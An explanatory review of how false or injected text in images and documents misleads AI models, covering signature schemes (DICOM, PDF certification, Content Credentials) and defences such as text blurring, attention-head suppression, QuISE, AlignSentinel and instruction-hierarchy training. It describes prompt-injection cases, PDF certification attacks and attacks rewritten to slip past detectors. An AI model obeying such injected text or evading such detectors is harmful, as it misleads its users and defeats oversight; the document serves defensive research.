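A failed check doesn't show what changed. One altered pixel in an empty corner produces the same failure as a forged diagnosis.

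A fraudster can create a new pair of keys in seconds and use them to sign a forged invoice, and the calculation in step 3 will still succeed. The recipient can detect the fraud only in step 4, by finding that no trusted authority has linked the key to the supplier.

### One X-ray from the scanner to a phone

Suppose a scanner signs a chest X-ray that has an R marker in the picture. A radiologist measures a shadow and adds "14 mm". Someone later exports the X-ray as a JPEG, and someone else photographs the JPEG on a screen with a phone that signs its photographs.

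| What happens | Which signatures are still valid | What they show about the words |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner signs the X-ray | The scanner's | The R was in the picture when the scanner signed it |
| The workstation saves "14 mm" separately, and the radiologist signs it | The scanner's and the radiologist's | The radiologist approved "14 mm", which was not in the scanner's picture |
| Alternatively, the workstation burns "14 mm" into a copy, and the radiologist signs the copy | On the copy, only the radiologist's | The radiologist approved a picture that contained both the R and "14 mm" |
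| Someone exports the copy as a JPEG | None | Nothing |
| Someone photographs the JPEG on a screen | The phone's, on the new photograph | The words were on the screen |

The scanner's signature identifies the machine. According to DICOM, service or installation engineers typically set up the key. If a radiographer puts the R marker on the wrong side, the scanner signs the image with the error in it, and the signature is still valid.

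Once the measurement is burned into the copy, no one can tell from that copy alone which words were there first. A hospital that kept the signed original can still find out by comparing the two images pixel by pixel.

DICOM stores the signature in the header, which viewers such as the one by Albera and colleagues drop when they export an image as a JPEG. Copying the signature into the JPEG wouldn't help, because compression changes the pixel values and therefore the fingerprint. The exporting program could sign the JPEG itself, but that signature would show only what the program had produced.

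A forger could type a false diagnosis onto a JPEG of a scan, then photograph the screen with a camera that signs its images. The photograph would have a valid signature even though the scan was forged. Better cameras wouldn't prevent this. *Signing Right Away* (2025) proposes a signed fingerprint of the final pixels, together with proof that certified software inside the camera made the fingerprint. *In-sensor cryptographic signature generation* moves signing into the sensor. Both make it harder to pass off an AI-generated picture as a photograph, but a camera using either method would still sign a photograph of a forged scan on a screen.

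### DICOM signatures

DICOM has had digital signatures since 2001. Each signature lists the parts of the file it covers, so software can sign an annotation separately from the image if the two are stored separately. DICOM (2025) also allows software to sign individual entries in a report, and calls this "a highly desirable feature". An annotation burned into the image can't have its own signature because DICOM treats the pixels as one block of data.

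A technician or physician who approves an image can add an authorisation signature. DICOM requires this signature to cover the pixels, any overlays and graphic annotations in the file, and any details that the signer could check on the screen. A later reader can confirm that the picture is the one the signer saw. Unless the signer obtains a timestamp from an outside service, the time of signing comes from the signer's own system, and DICOM warns that nobody can fully verify it.

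The recipient may never see the scanner's signature. Under an optional set of DICOM rules, each system that passes an image on removes any signatures that small format changes may have broken, then signs the parts it could verify. A doctor at another hospital may therefore have only the archive's signature and has to trust that the archive checked the scanner's.

Hospitals have made little use of digital signatures. *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* found in 2020 that very few scanners could sign images. Hospitals didn't ask for the feature because their other equipment couldn't use it, so manufacturers didn't build it. Hospitals also had no standard way to issue and renew certificates for all their machines. *DICOM Structured Reporting and Cancer Clinical Trials Results* had already described this as an obstacle in 2007.

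There is no good count of signed scans for 2026, but they appear to be uncommon. *Cryptography Update for Digital Signature and Media Storage Security*, a March 2026 draft by Zhang, Ge and colleagues, notes that most certification authorities and software no longer support the certificate format that DICOM specifies. The current rules also require software that checks signatures to accept fingerprints made with MD5, although researchers have long been able to create two different files with the same MD5 fingerprint.

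Radiology researchers are still recommending that signatures be introduced. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) suggests automatically attaching a signature linked to the technologist when the image is captured. This would connect the X-ray to the person who probably placed the R, which a scanner's key can't do.

### Signed and certified PDFs

PDFs have two main kinds of signature. An approval signature covers one state of the document, including its text, stamps and comments. A certification signature also lets the author permit some later changes, such as filling in a form, adding a second signature or, at the most permissive level, adding comments.

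Neither kind of signature is designed to sign a comment by itself. But PDF software can save later changes at the end of the file and leave the signed version intact. If a manager adds an "APPROVED" stamp to a signed PDF and signs again, a program can recover the earlier version and show that the stamp was not in it.

*Vulnerability Report Attacks on PDF Certification* (Rohlmann, Mladenov and colleagues, 2021) describes two types of attack that use the permitted changes, one through comments and the other through an added signature. Both could cover certified text with different content while the certification stayed valid. In an example from SoS-VO's *Two New Attacks Break PDF Certification*, the second party to a contract changes the wording a reader sees while adding their own signature.

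The researchers' explanation, *Crash Course*, notes that a user could not detect some of these alterations, even if they covered an important point in a contract. IDM's *Attacks on PDF certification, and what you can do about them* adds that attackers could stop some PDF readers from listing the added comment.

The attacks placed other content over the certified text without breaking the cryptography. The certified text was still in the file and still matched its fingerprint, but the reader saw what was on top of it. An AI system could be misled in the same way if its software checked the signature and then gave the model an image of the altered page. The software should instead recover the certified version and make the image from that.

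Gizmodo reported that most PDF readers had already patched the flaws. But Rohlmann and colleagues traced the attacks to the PDF specification, so software that follows it without extra checks may still be vulnerable. IDM advises authors not to choose the permission level that allows comments, since few people need to comment on a signed document.

People commonly sign PDFs when they agree to contracts online. Nobody appears to have counted how many ordinary invoices and letters have a signature in 2026.

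### Content Credentials

Content Credentials are signed records of where a picture, video or document came from and how people or programs have edited it. The standard comes from C2PA, an industry coalition whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. Each record contains statements about the file, such as "this camera took the picture", and a fingerprint that ties the record to the content.

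A record can partly separate an annotation from the image. According to the change list in C2PA's specification, version 2.3 added an action for adding markup, and earlier versions introduced ways to refer to a region of an image and to attach a record to a single object in a PDF. A program could therefore record that it had added marks to one corner of a scan. But the main fingerprint still covers the whole picture, and the description of the marks is only as reliable as the program that wrote it.

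The record doesn't usually identify the person who added the marks. Since version 2.0 of the C2PA specification, the standard signer has been hardware or software, and recording a person's identity requires an optional extension.

A valid signature can also cover an unrecorded change. C2PA describes someone who crops a picture in a program that doesn't support Content Credentials, then opens it in one that does. When the second program signs the result, its signature implicitly covers the crop. The same would happen if someone added a forged stamp in the first program. The second program should record whether the older credential still matched the picture, so a recipient may see the problem by checking the full history, but will miss it by checking only that the latest signature is valid.

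Signature checking also has weaknesses. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, analysed recent versions of the standard and tested several products. In one case, a photographer had got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature as valid. Another tool, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, but neither tool mentioned the revocation.

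The standard lets software skip an online check for revoked certificates because the query can reveal which file someone is looking at. Skipping the check protects privacy, but it also lets a forger keep using a stolen key.

Golaszewski and colleagues could also replace the time of signing without detection, and change the location stored with a Google Pixel 10 Pro photograph. The fingerprint deliberately left out the part of the file containing the location so that people could remove it later. Words in the pixels don't have this weakness if the fingerprint covers all the pixels. Credentials can also expire, so an unchanged file can fail the checks. A picture from a pilot scheme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later for this reason.

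C2PA has fixed some of these problems, but Golaszewski and colleagues found that version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns. They advise against relying on Content Credentials for legal evidence or financial disclosures.

Content Credentials have probably spread faster than DICOM signatures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Leica released the first consumer camera with them in 2023, that Adobe builds them into its creative software, and that image generators attach them to their output. TikTok announced in July 2026 that it was joining C2PA's steering committee (*TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling*, The News International, 2026). But screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove the credentials.

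If a picture has lost its record, C2PA lets software find the record online by using an invisible watermark in the picture or a fingerprint that tolerates small changes. A match doesn't prove that the picture is unchanged. If someone adds a false label to a screenshot, the watermark may survive and lead to the genuine record of the original. The software would then have to compare the screenshot with the original to find the label.

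### What a signature adds to a label's legitimacy

A signature directly supports two of the five properties that make embedded text legitimate: origin and integrity. It identifies the holder of the key, who may not be the author of the words. When a camera signs a photograph of a road sign, for example, the signature doesn't show who put up the sign. The signature also protects the image only from changes made after signing, so it doesn't expose a forged stamp that was already in the picture.

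A signer's authority depends on a separate policy, such as a company's list of whose keys can approve payments and up to what amount. A supplier's valid signature on an invoice marked "approved" would prove that the supplier sent it, but the list would show that the supplier can't approve it. Similarly, the document that first proposed signatures for DICOM offers proof of identity and integrity and leaves other aspects of security to a broader policy.

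A digital signature does not show that the signed text is accurate. C2PA (2025) makes no judgement about whether the information in a credential is true, and *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that a legitimate signer can sign a misleading statement. A recipient may still have good reason to believe a signed label, but *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) notes that this depends on how much the recipient trusts the signer.

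A signature also does not establish relevance. Someone can submit the same signed invoice twice, by fraud or by mistake, and both copies will pass the signature check. The company has to compare the invoice number with its payment records to avoid paying again.

Signatures are therefore more useful for commands than for claims. Once a company knows whose key signed a command and what that person may order, it has most of what it needs to decide whether to follow it. It still has to check whether a signed claim is true.

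### When there is no signature

Most text that a model processes will have no digital signature. Road signs and handwritten notes on delivery slips don't have one, and an exported copy or photograph of a signed scan usually lacks the original's signature.

A rule that rejected all unsigned text would be wrongful discarding on a large scale. Let *f* be the share of unsigned labels that are false. For every false label that the rule keeps out, it discards

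(1 − *f*)/*f*

true ones. If the knee X-rays that Quinsten and colleagues checked had all been unsigned, the rule would have discarded about 259 correct side markers for each wrong one. Rejection would make sense only if believing a wrong marker did more than 259 times as much harm as losing a correct one. With an account number on an invoice the harm from a false one might be that large, but the company can look up the supplier's real account instead of rejecting the invoice.

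C2PA says "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust media without credentials. Adding credentials is optional, and C2PA does not want everyone to treat files without them as second-class.

The strongest argument for accepting only signed images is that an attacker can remove a signature. *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* notes that if a hospital accepts both signed and unsigned images, someone who alters a signed image can avoid detection by stripping the signature. Signing only some files therefore gives little protection against forgery, because a forger can send an unsigned one.

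The solution is to set a separate rule for unsigned images from each source. If a scanner has signed every image since January, an unsigned image that supposedly came from it in March deserves investigation. A missing signature means almost nothing for a newly digitised old X-ray film. To apply these rules, the hospital needs its own list of which machines sign, because a forger could also change the machine's name in the file.

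### Signed instructions for AI agents

Some researchers want to use signatures to separate a user's instructions from injected text, because models can't reliably do this themselves. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that training models to give trusted instructions more weight reduces the risk without eliminating it. Because an attacker can write "signature verified" in a picture, ordinary software has to check the signature and keep the result where the picture's text can't alter it.

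Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, propose signatures for prompts, so that software can trace an instruction back to its source even after several agents have passed it on. They protect the other material that an agent collects with a hash chain. In a basic hash chain, the fingerprint at step *i* is

*c*ᵢ = *H*(*c*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *m*ᵢ)

where *H* calculates a fingerprint, *m*ᵢ is the new item and ‖ joins it to the previous fingerprint. If someone later changes an early item, every fingerprint after it changes too, so the alteration shows up when software compares the chain with a protected copy of the latest fingerprint.

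Software then checks the agent's behaviour against the organisation's policies. Rajagopalan and Rao prove four theorems about these policies, including that an agent under an attacker's control can't violate them. In tests with representative attacks from six categories, their system detected every attack and raised no false alarms. This is a strong result for actions that a policy can clearly forbid. But a hash chain protects whatever someone puts into it, even an invoice whose account number was false from the start.

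The enforcement also has to come after the model has read the document. Suppose a manager signs an instruction to pay invoice 1047, up to £1,500, to the supplier's account on file. The invoice contains injected text with a fraudster's account number, and the model requests a payment to that account. The payment software compares the request with the signed instruction and refuses it because the accounts don't match. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) argues more generally that a carefully designed system may stay secure even if the model inside it is vulnerable.

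The protection depends on how precisely the manager worded the instruction. If the manager had signed "pay this invoice to the account shown on it", the payment software would have found a valid signature and sent the money to the fraudster.

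## Can a filter remove injected text and keep real labels?

A filter can undo most of the damage from false text when the picture alone answers the question. It does much worse when the answer depends on the text, because current filters cannot tell a true label from a false one. More selective filters remove less, but they choose text by whether it affects the question or gives an unwanted command, and neither test shows whether the text is true.

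### Blurring all the text

The simplest filter uses OCR software to find all the text in a picture and blurs it before the model receives the picture. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) compared this filter with their own, more elaborate defence on five sizes of CLIP, the system that mistook a labelled apple for an iPod. CLIP had to sort pictures into 100 kinds of animal and object, and each attacked picture had the name of a wrong kind printed on it.

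Their own defence changes the model instead of the picture. CLIP's image encoder contains attention heads, small units that each gather information from some patches of the picture more than others. The five encoders have between 144 and 576 heads. For each head, Hufe and colleagues added up over many pictures the share

*T* = (attention to patches with text) / (attention to all patches)

and then switched heads off one at a time, starting with the highest *T*. A head stayed off if this improved accuracy on attacked pictures and kept accuracy on ordinary ones within about one percentage point of the original. They ended up switching off 4.5–10.1% of the heads. The table averages the results over the five sizes.

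| Defence | Correct on ordinary pictures | Correct on pictures with a false word |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 52.3% |
| Blur all text | 81.2% | 76.8% |
| Switch off text-reading heads | 81.0% | 72.4% |
| Both | 81.0% | 76.2% |

Blurring recovered about 85% of the accuracy lost to the false words, and it worked better than switching off the heads at every size. Some of the remaining loss is probably because the blurred patch can hide part of the animal. Blurring also needs an OCR pass for every picture, whereas switching off the heads needs no further work once it is done.

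The result depends on the task. The added word was always wrong and the correct answer was always the animal or object in the picture, so CLIP lost nothing useful when the word disappeared. Blurring all the text on an invoice would remove a forged approval, but also the total, the date and the supplier's name. A car with this filter could not read the "TURN RIGHT" sign at a roadblock.

Switching off the heads has the same drawback. Hufe and colleagues gave CLIP pictures of single words and asked it to choose the matching word from a list. With the heads off, accuracy fell by 8 to 30 points, and the smallest model's fell from about 56% to 25%. They advise against using the altered models for any task that benefits from reading.

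The loss may be acceptable where pictures rarely contain useful text. On one set of skin photographs, false words cut the accuracy of a medical version of CLIP from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off its text-reading heads raised it to 81.4%. X-rays are a harder case because switching off these heads would probably make a model worse at reading R markers. Hufe and colleagues found that an X-ray version of CLIP represented text more strongly than the skin version, and they suggest that the R markers in its training images may be the reason.

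### Why the change to the model helps less in a full system

Hufe and colleagues' method protects only the single token that CLIP uses to summarize an image. Vision-language models usually receive the tokens for all the patches, so text in the image can still reach the language model.

Liu, Ye and colleagues measured how much this matters in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026). On CLIP, their method of choosing heads raised average accuracy on one set of attacked pictures from 55.1% to 71.7%. When they switched off the chosen heads in seven vision-language models, so that the heads no longer contributed to any patch, average accuracy on attacked pictures rose by 0.01 to 1.73 percentage points. They call the gains substantial in the abstract, but one model that improved from 70.1% to 71.7% still answered more than a quarter of the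 questions wrong.

The test questions came from a benchmark that Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues introduced in *Read or Ignore?* (2025). It pairs two versions of the same scene, one in which the model needs to read the text and one in which it should ignore it. They found that neither strong models nor existing defences handled both well.

A November 2026 experiment helps explain why switching off heads can't separate good labels from bad ones. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, ranked heads by how strongly they responded to real words, then repeated the ranking with scrambled letter shapes. The two rankings were almost identical in a small CLIP model (correlation 0.98) and similar in a larger one (0.79). The heads respond to the shapes of writing, whatever it means, and a correct "14 mm" has much the same shapes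 as a false one.

The same paper tries suppressing a head only when it is unusually active. This cut the average loss on ordinary pictures from 1.0 to 0.2 points with one method of choosing the heads, and from 0.4 to 0.3 with another. But the team set the normal level of activity using pictures with no added text, so a genuine label could presumably trigger the suppression as easily as a false one.

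### Replacing only the text that could affect the answer

QuISE, the August 2026 filter by Lu and colleagues, leaves most text alone and changes only text that might affect the answer to the current question. It doesn't need access to the model's internals.

Lu and colleagues first tested which changes to false text make models more accurate. On 600 attacked pictures, two models averaged 57% correct. Changing the look of the text, for example with another font, lower contrast or a light blur, raised this to 65%. Changing or deleting its meaning raised it to 87%, close to the 89% on pictures without false text. A blur therefore has to make the words unreadable to help much. In a second test, replacement words had little effect on the answer if they were irrelevant to the question.

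QuISE uses these findings as follows:

1. The model answers the question from the original picture.
2. The model lists the text it can read, and OCR software finds the position of each piece.
3. The model selects the pieces that might affect its answer.
4. Software paints over them. From a fixed list of abstract words, the model approves two replacements for each piece that are unrelated to both the question and the picture.
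5. Software makes two copies of the picture, each with a different set of replacement words.
6. The model answers the question from each copy.
7. If the two new answers are valid and identical, QuISE returns that answer. Otherwise it returns the original one.

If *y*₀ is the answer from the original picture and *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the answers from the copies, the final answer is

*ŷ* = *y*₁ if *y*₁ and *y*₂ are valid and *y*₁ = *y*₂, and *y*₀ otherwise.

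A refusal or an empty answer is not valid. If any step fails, for instance because the software can't locate the text, QuISE keeps the original answer.

The table works through two invented cases.

| | Apple with a note reading "iPod" | Bar chart with "47" above the bar for March |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What is this object? | What were sales in March? |
| Answer from the original | iPod | 47 |
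| Answer from the first copy | Apple | 40 |
| Answer from the second copy | Apple | Cannot tell |
| Final answer | Apple | 47 |

The apple is easy to recognise without the note, so the model's responses to the copies agree and the false answer disappears. When the number is removed from the chart, the model can only guess or fail to answer, so its responses differ and the chart's genuine value remains.

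### How well QuISE works

Lu and colleagues tested four models on 8,558 attacked pictures and report two rates. The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that QuISE corrected, among questions a model answered correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. The harm rate is the share of right answers that QuISE turned into errors, among questions a model answered correctly despite the attack.

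| Model | Correct under attack | Correct with QuISE | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.8% | 78.0% | 73.9% | 0.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 43.8% | 73.3% | 75.0% | 0.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 33.2% | 63.4% | 70.3% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% | 85.8% | 67.9% | 0.8% |

Asking the model to inspect the picture for suspicious text before answering worked far less well, correcting 19–29% of the errors and making 2–13% of the correct answers wrong. QuISE helped most on the hardest set, where a vision-language model had written the misleading text. It raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy there from 17% to 64%. The models tested are small or older, and the paper has no results for the leading models of late 2026.

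The harm rate of 0.5–1.1% counts only attacked pictures, so it doesn't show how often QuISE spoils an answer that depends on a genuine label. Lu and colleagues measured that separately with 1,000 questions that required reading signs and other genuine text in ordinary photographs. With QuISE, Qwen2.5-VL kept 80.5% of its original score.

Other versions of the filter lost more. Qwen2.5-VL kept 40.5% of its score when the filter used only one edited copy and no check for agreement. Deleting the selected text worked slightly better than QuISE against attacks, by 0.9–2.5 points on the three open models, but kept 37–42 points less of the score on text-reading questions. QuISE turned no correct answers into errors in 9,006 predictions on pictures of aircraft, food and everyday objects, where the question had nothing to do with text.

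With Qwen2.5-VL, QuISE corrects about 74 of every 100 errors caused by attacks but loses about 20 of every 100 correct answers that depend on text. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, these figures suggest the filter is worth using only when there is more than about one attack-caused error for every four correct text-based answers. Few hospitals or accounts departments are likely to face so many attacks. A user who mostly asks about objects and rarely needs the text could benefit at a much lower rate of attack.

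### When the picture suggests its own answer

QuISE protects a genuine label only if the model cannot answer without it. Suppose a knee X-ray has a correct R marker, and the model answers "right" when the user asks which knee it is. QuISE then replaces the marker in two copies of the image, so the model has to judge from the position of the fibula. If it misreads the bones in the same way on both copies, it answers "left" twice, and QuISE returns "left" without telling the user that the image had a marker.

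The same error could happen with the chart in the earlier example. If it has gridlines, the model might estimate 45 from the bar's height on both copies, and QuISE would replace the exact printed value with the estimate.

Getting the same answer from both copies is weak evidence that the answer is right, because the same model produced both answers and the copies show the same knee. Replacing what the marker indicates with the model's own reading improves accuracy only if the model reads the bones more accurately than the radiographers place the markers.

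Even pure guessing can produce agreement. If the picture gives no clue and the model guesses separately on each copy from *k* equally likely options, the chance that both guesses are the same wrong option is

(*k* − 1)/*k*²

This is 1/4 for a question with two options, such as left or right, 3/16 with four options, and less than 1/20 with twenty. The fallback is therefore weakest for yes-or-no questions, unless the model answers "can't tell".

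Lu and colleagues' results suggest that mistakes shared across copies are the larger problem. With one copy, Qwen2.5-VL lost about 60% of its score on text-reading questions. Requiring two copies to agree reduced the loss to 20%, but requiring three reduced it only to 17%. If the copies had led to mistakes independently, the third should have helped much more. Most of the remaining losses are probably on questions where the model makes the same mistake whatever the replacement word is.

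None of the QuISE tests covers a genuine label whose information is partly visible in the picture. The text was irrelevant in the aircraft, food and object tests and essential in the reading tests. Many medical labels fall between the two, including side markers and a pathologist's note of the tumour stage. Someone could measure the effect on these labels by running QuISE on correctly labelled scans and counting how many correct answers change.

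A changed answer could still be a useful warning. If the model answers "right" for the original picture and "left" for both copies, it has detected a conflict between the marker and the bones, which a radiographer would want to know about. QuISE keeps the answer based on the bones and doesn't report the conflict.

### Looking for commands that conflict with the task

A detector can leave the content alone and look only for unwanted commands. AlignSentinel, the February 2026 detector by Jia and colleagues, sorts text by whether it contains no instruction, an instruction that agrees with the user's task, or one that conflicts with it. In one of their examples, a user asks a shopping agent for discounts on Nike shoes. A web page that lists a 10% discount contains no instruction. Added advice to apply the coupon at checkout agrees with the task, while an instruction to help with a resale scam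 conflicts with it.

AlignSentinel doesn't judge the wording directly. It uses attention scores from inside the language model, which measure how much the processing of one token draws on another. For each token *i* in the outside text *x* and each token *j* in the user's instruction *s*, it collects the scores from every head in every layer into a list **z**ᵢⱼ. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads would give 1,024 numbers for each pair. The simpler version of the detector averages the lists over all pairs,

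**z̄** = (1 / |*x*||*s*|) Σᵢ Σⱼ **z**ᵢⱼ

where |*x*| and |*s*| are the numbers of tokens, and a small neural network then assigns the text to one of the three groups. The other version processes each list with a small network before averaging, which preserves more detail and usually works better. The signal exists because text with a conflicting instruction tends to draw less on the user's instruction than other text does.

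Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o write test cases for 80 agents in eight fields, such as shopping and coding. They trained the detector on eight agents in each field and tested it on the other two. For injected text in the output of an agent's tools, the better version of the detector wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless outputs on average and missed 2–3% of harmful ones. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed 70–100% of the harmful outputs, depending on the field.

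On test material from other researchers, AlignSentinel made more false alarms. The simpler version wrongly flagged 3%, 9% or 15% of harmless inputs, depending on which of three language models supplied the attention scores. The better version wrongly flagged 0–6% and missed up to 5% of attacks. Jia and colleagues also had software rewrite the attacks to get past the simpler version. That version then missed 5–8% of them instead of none, but the rewritten attacks' success rate against models without the detector fell from 41–49% to 17–20%.

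All of this concerns text. Jia and colleagues leave agents that handle images to future work, and the method doesn't transfer directly. A developer could run OCR on a picture and give AlignSentinel the transcript, but AlignSentinel would miss any text the OCR missed and have no evidence of who wrote what. Using attention scores for the picture itself is harder. Srivastava and colleagues describe a sequence in which the visual tokens come before the user's words. In most language models a token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the scores AlignSentinel needs would not exist unless the developer put the user's words before the picture.

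AlignSentinel can sort text correctly and still let a false claim through, such as a fraudster's account number on an invoice, a false tumour stage on a pathology slide, or advice to apply a discount that doesn't exist.

### False alarms on 10,000 slides

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when injected text is much rarer than genuine labels. If a pathology department scans 10,000 slides, about 1,810 would have genuine pen marks, based on the 18.1% rate in the German survey by Clusmann and colleagues. The example assumes that 2 other slides have injected text, and that the detector catches 95% of injected text, wrongly flags 2% of slides with genuine marks, and flags no unmarked slides. It would then flag about 36 slides with genuine marks and about 2 with injected text.

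The detector then raises

0.02 × 1,810 ≈ 36 false alarms

0.95 × 2 = 1.9 true alarms

so only 1.9 of about 38 alarms, or 5%, are true. The table changes the false-alarm rate and keeps everything else the same.

| Genuine marks wrongly flagged | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 272 | 1.9 | 0.7% |
| 2% | 36 | 1.9 | 5% |
| 1% | 18 | 1.9 | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 51% |

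For half the alarms to be true, the detector could wrongly flag at most about one genuine mark in 950. Restricting it to slides with readable text would help a little. About 1,205 of the 1,810 marked slides in the survey, or two thirds, had some, so false alarms would fall from 36 to 24.

The harm from 36 false alarms depends on how the department handles flagged marks. If the software deletes them all, the department loses 36 genuine marks to remove about two false ones. If a technician checks the flagged slides instead, they have to look at only 38 of the 10,000 slides. But a technician who has seen 19 false alarms for every true one may stop looking carefully.

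QuISE would do much more harm here. It would make about 235 correct answers wrong and fix at most two wrong ones. This estimate assumes that the department asks a question about each of the 1,205 slides with readable text, that a model would answer all of them correctly by reading the label, and that QuISE lowers the score by the same fifth as it did for Qwen2.5-VL.

The assumed 95% detection rate is generous when the injected text is a false claim. An attacker who wants to change a diagnosis can write a tumour stage in the same form a pathologist would use, as Clusmann and colleagues did with their false labels. A detector that relies on wording or appearance would be no more likely to flag that label than a genuine one. If it flagged both at the same 2% rate, it would catch an average of 0.04 of the two false labels and still raise 36 false alarms.

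## Can training teach a model to read embedded text without obeying it?

Training can make a model much less likely to obey commands in a picture, and one method reduced obedience to zero on its test images. That method may have taught the model to overlook a particular kind of text block rather than to read it without obeying. Training has also been much less effective against false claims than against commands.

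### Ranking the sources of instructions

A model in a commercial service gets instructions from several sources. The company running the service writes a system message with standing rules, the user types requests, and tools such as a web browser bring in outside content. An instruction hierarchy ranks these sources so that the model follows the higher-ranked one when two conflict. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar, 2026) traces the idea to a 2024 proposal by Wallace and colleagues, which ranked the system message first, the user second and tool output last.

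Developers can teach the ranking with examples. In some, the user's request conflicts with the system message, and training rewards the model for following the system message. In others, the two are compatible, and training rewards the model for doing what the user asked. Without the compatible examples, a model could score well by ignoring all user requests.

OpenAI calls its ranking of instructions the chain of command. *Our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, March 2026) explains that instructions can come from OpenAI, developers and users, each with an authority level. *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 edition, gives the order as OpenAI's platform rules, developers, users and then default guidelines. Untrusted data comes last, and the model ignores instructions in it by default. The model doesn't always obey high-ranking instructions either, since OpenAI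 (2025) also has it refuse some harmful requests from users and developers.

Anthropic uses the word "principals" for the parties its models work for. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* lists them as Anthropic, the operators who build services on its models, and the end users.

Text in an image or attachment therefore ranks below all of these parties and counts only as information. These documents describe intended behaviour, and only tests can show how closely a model follows it.

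### Hierarchy training with pictures

Most hierarchy training has used typed text. Sansoterra and colleagues tested whether it carries over to pictures. They started with 7,192 typed examples, half of which had a conflict between the system message and the user's request. For example, the system message might require exactly three paragraphs, and the user might ask for something that breaks this rule. They then made a second set by turning the text of each user request into a picture. A program checked which instruction the model had followed and rewarded the model accordingly.

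The table shows how often a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, fully complied with harmful requests that involved images. Every version except the first also had written safety rules in the system message.

| Version of the model | Request printed in the image | Request clear only from image and typed text together |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.0% | 29.0% |
| With written rules only | 13.8% | 27.0% |
| Trained on typed examples | 9.8% | 11.2% |
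| Trained on image examples | 8.5% | 7.4% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.0% | 5.4% |

Training on typed examples helped with pictures, and training on the mixture helped more, although none of the examples concerned safety. The benefit was less consistent on a third test, where the model first had to decode the text. On that test, the larger 8B model did better with the written rules alone (10.6%) than after any of the three kinds of training (15–19%).

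In all these tests the attacker was the user, who was trying to get around the developer's rules. Sansoterra and colleagues therefore told the models to treat instructions in images as part of the user's input. This protects the developer from the user. But when a user submits an invoice, it gives any command the supplier printed there the same authority as the user's own request, so it doesn't protect the user from the supplier.

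*MM-IFEval-Pro* (Xiao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) trained models on an exercise that comes closer to reading without obeying. Each picture contains a short written task, such as classifying a restaurant review as positive or negative, but the user asks the model only to read out the text. Qwen3-VL-8B replied "Negative" to one of these pictures before training and copied out all the text afterwards. The model earns the reward only if its copy differs from the printed text by less than about 10% of the characters, so it gets no reward for ignoring the text or obeying it.

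Training raised the model's overall benchmark score from 78.7% to 89.3%. But most of the benchmark covers other kinds of instruction, and the same training without the copying examples reached 88.4%. The overall score is therefore weak evidence of how often the model still followed the printed instructions. Its score on OCRBench, a separate test of reading text in images, stayed at about 90%, so the training did not harm its reading.

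A model can pass the copying task by learning to copy text whenever someone asks. The task also doesn't test whether the text is true, so a model that accurately copies a fraudster's account number gets a perfect score.

### Typed commands against printed ones

Current models already give instructions in images less weight than typed ones. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on pairs of conflicting instructions, one typed and one in an image, such as to reply in French and to reply in German. When the models received only one instruction, they followed it nearly every time, whether it was typed or in an image. When they received both, they followed the typed one from 2 times (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 300 times (Kimi-K2.6) as often as the one in the image.

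Zhang and colleagues think this happens because developers teach models to follow instructions mainly with typed examples, while images appear in training as things to describe or answer questions about. To test this, they compared four models before and after instruction training. In Qwen3.5-9B, the training raised the success rate of typed attacks from 2.4% to 69.0%, but raised the rate for printed attacks only from 0% to 4.8%. The other three models showed the same pattern, though the difference was small in two.

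A defence called Pictionary uses this weakness of printed commands. Software draws all outside text, such as an email or a web page, as black letters on a white background and gives the model the picture. The system message and the user's request stay as typed text. The picture keeps all the outside text, so a model that reads text in images well can still use the document.

In a test of 56 combinations of a document task and an attacker's goal, seven fixed attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 mini in 75% of cases with typed text and in none with pictures. The defence was weaker for some other models, cutting the success rate from 100% to 64% for Grok 4.3 and from 98% to 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zhang and colleagues then used software to search for stronger attacks, including attacks on the pictures themselves. The defence cut the share of cases in which at least one of these attacks worked from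 100% to 17.8% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 98.2% to 10.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Replacing text with pictures of it can hurt a model's performance more when the task requires exact reading. Three models completed customer-service tasks almost as often with pictures as with text. On software repairs, where one wrong character can spoil the result, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini each lost 9–10 percentage points, while Kimi-K2.6 lost nothing. Account numbers must also be read exactly, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a reading error may appear as a confident wrong answer.

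Changes in training could also remove the protection. Zhang and colleagues trained three models on harmless instructions printed in images, and attacks through images then succeeded 13–19 percentage points more often. Companies that train agents to operate a computer from screenshots could accidentally cause the same change. So could Sansoterra and colleagues' image training, since half of its examples reward the model for carrying out a printed request. Their tests wouldn't reveal this, because the harmful requests in them came from the user.

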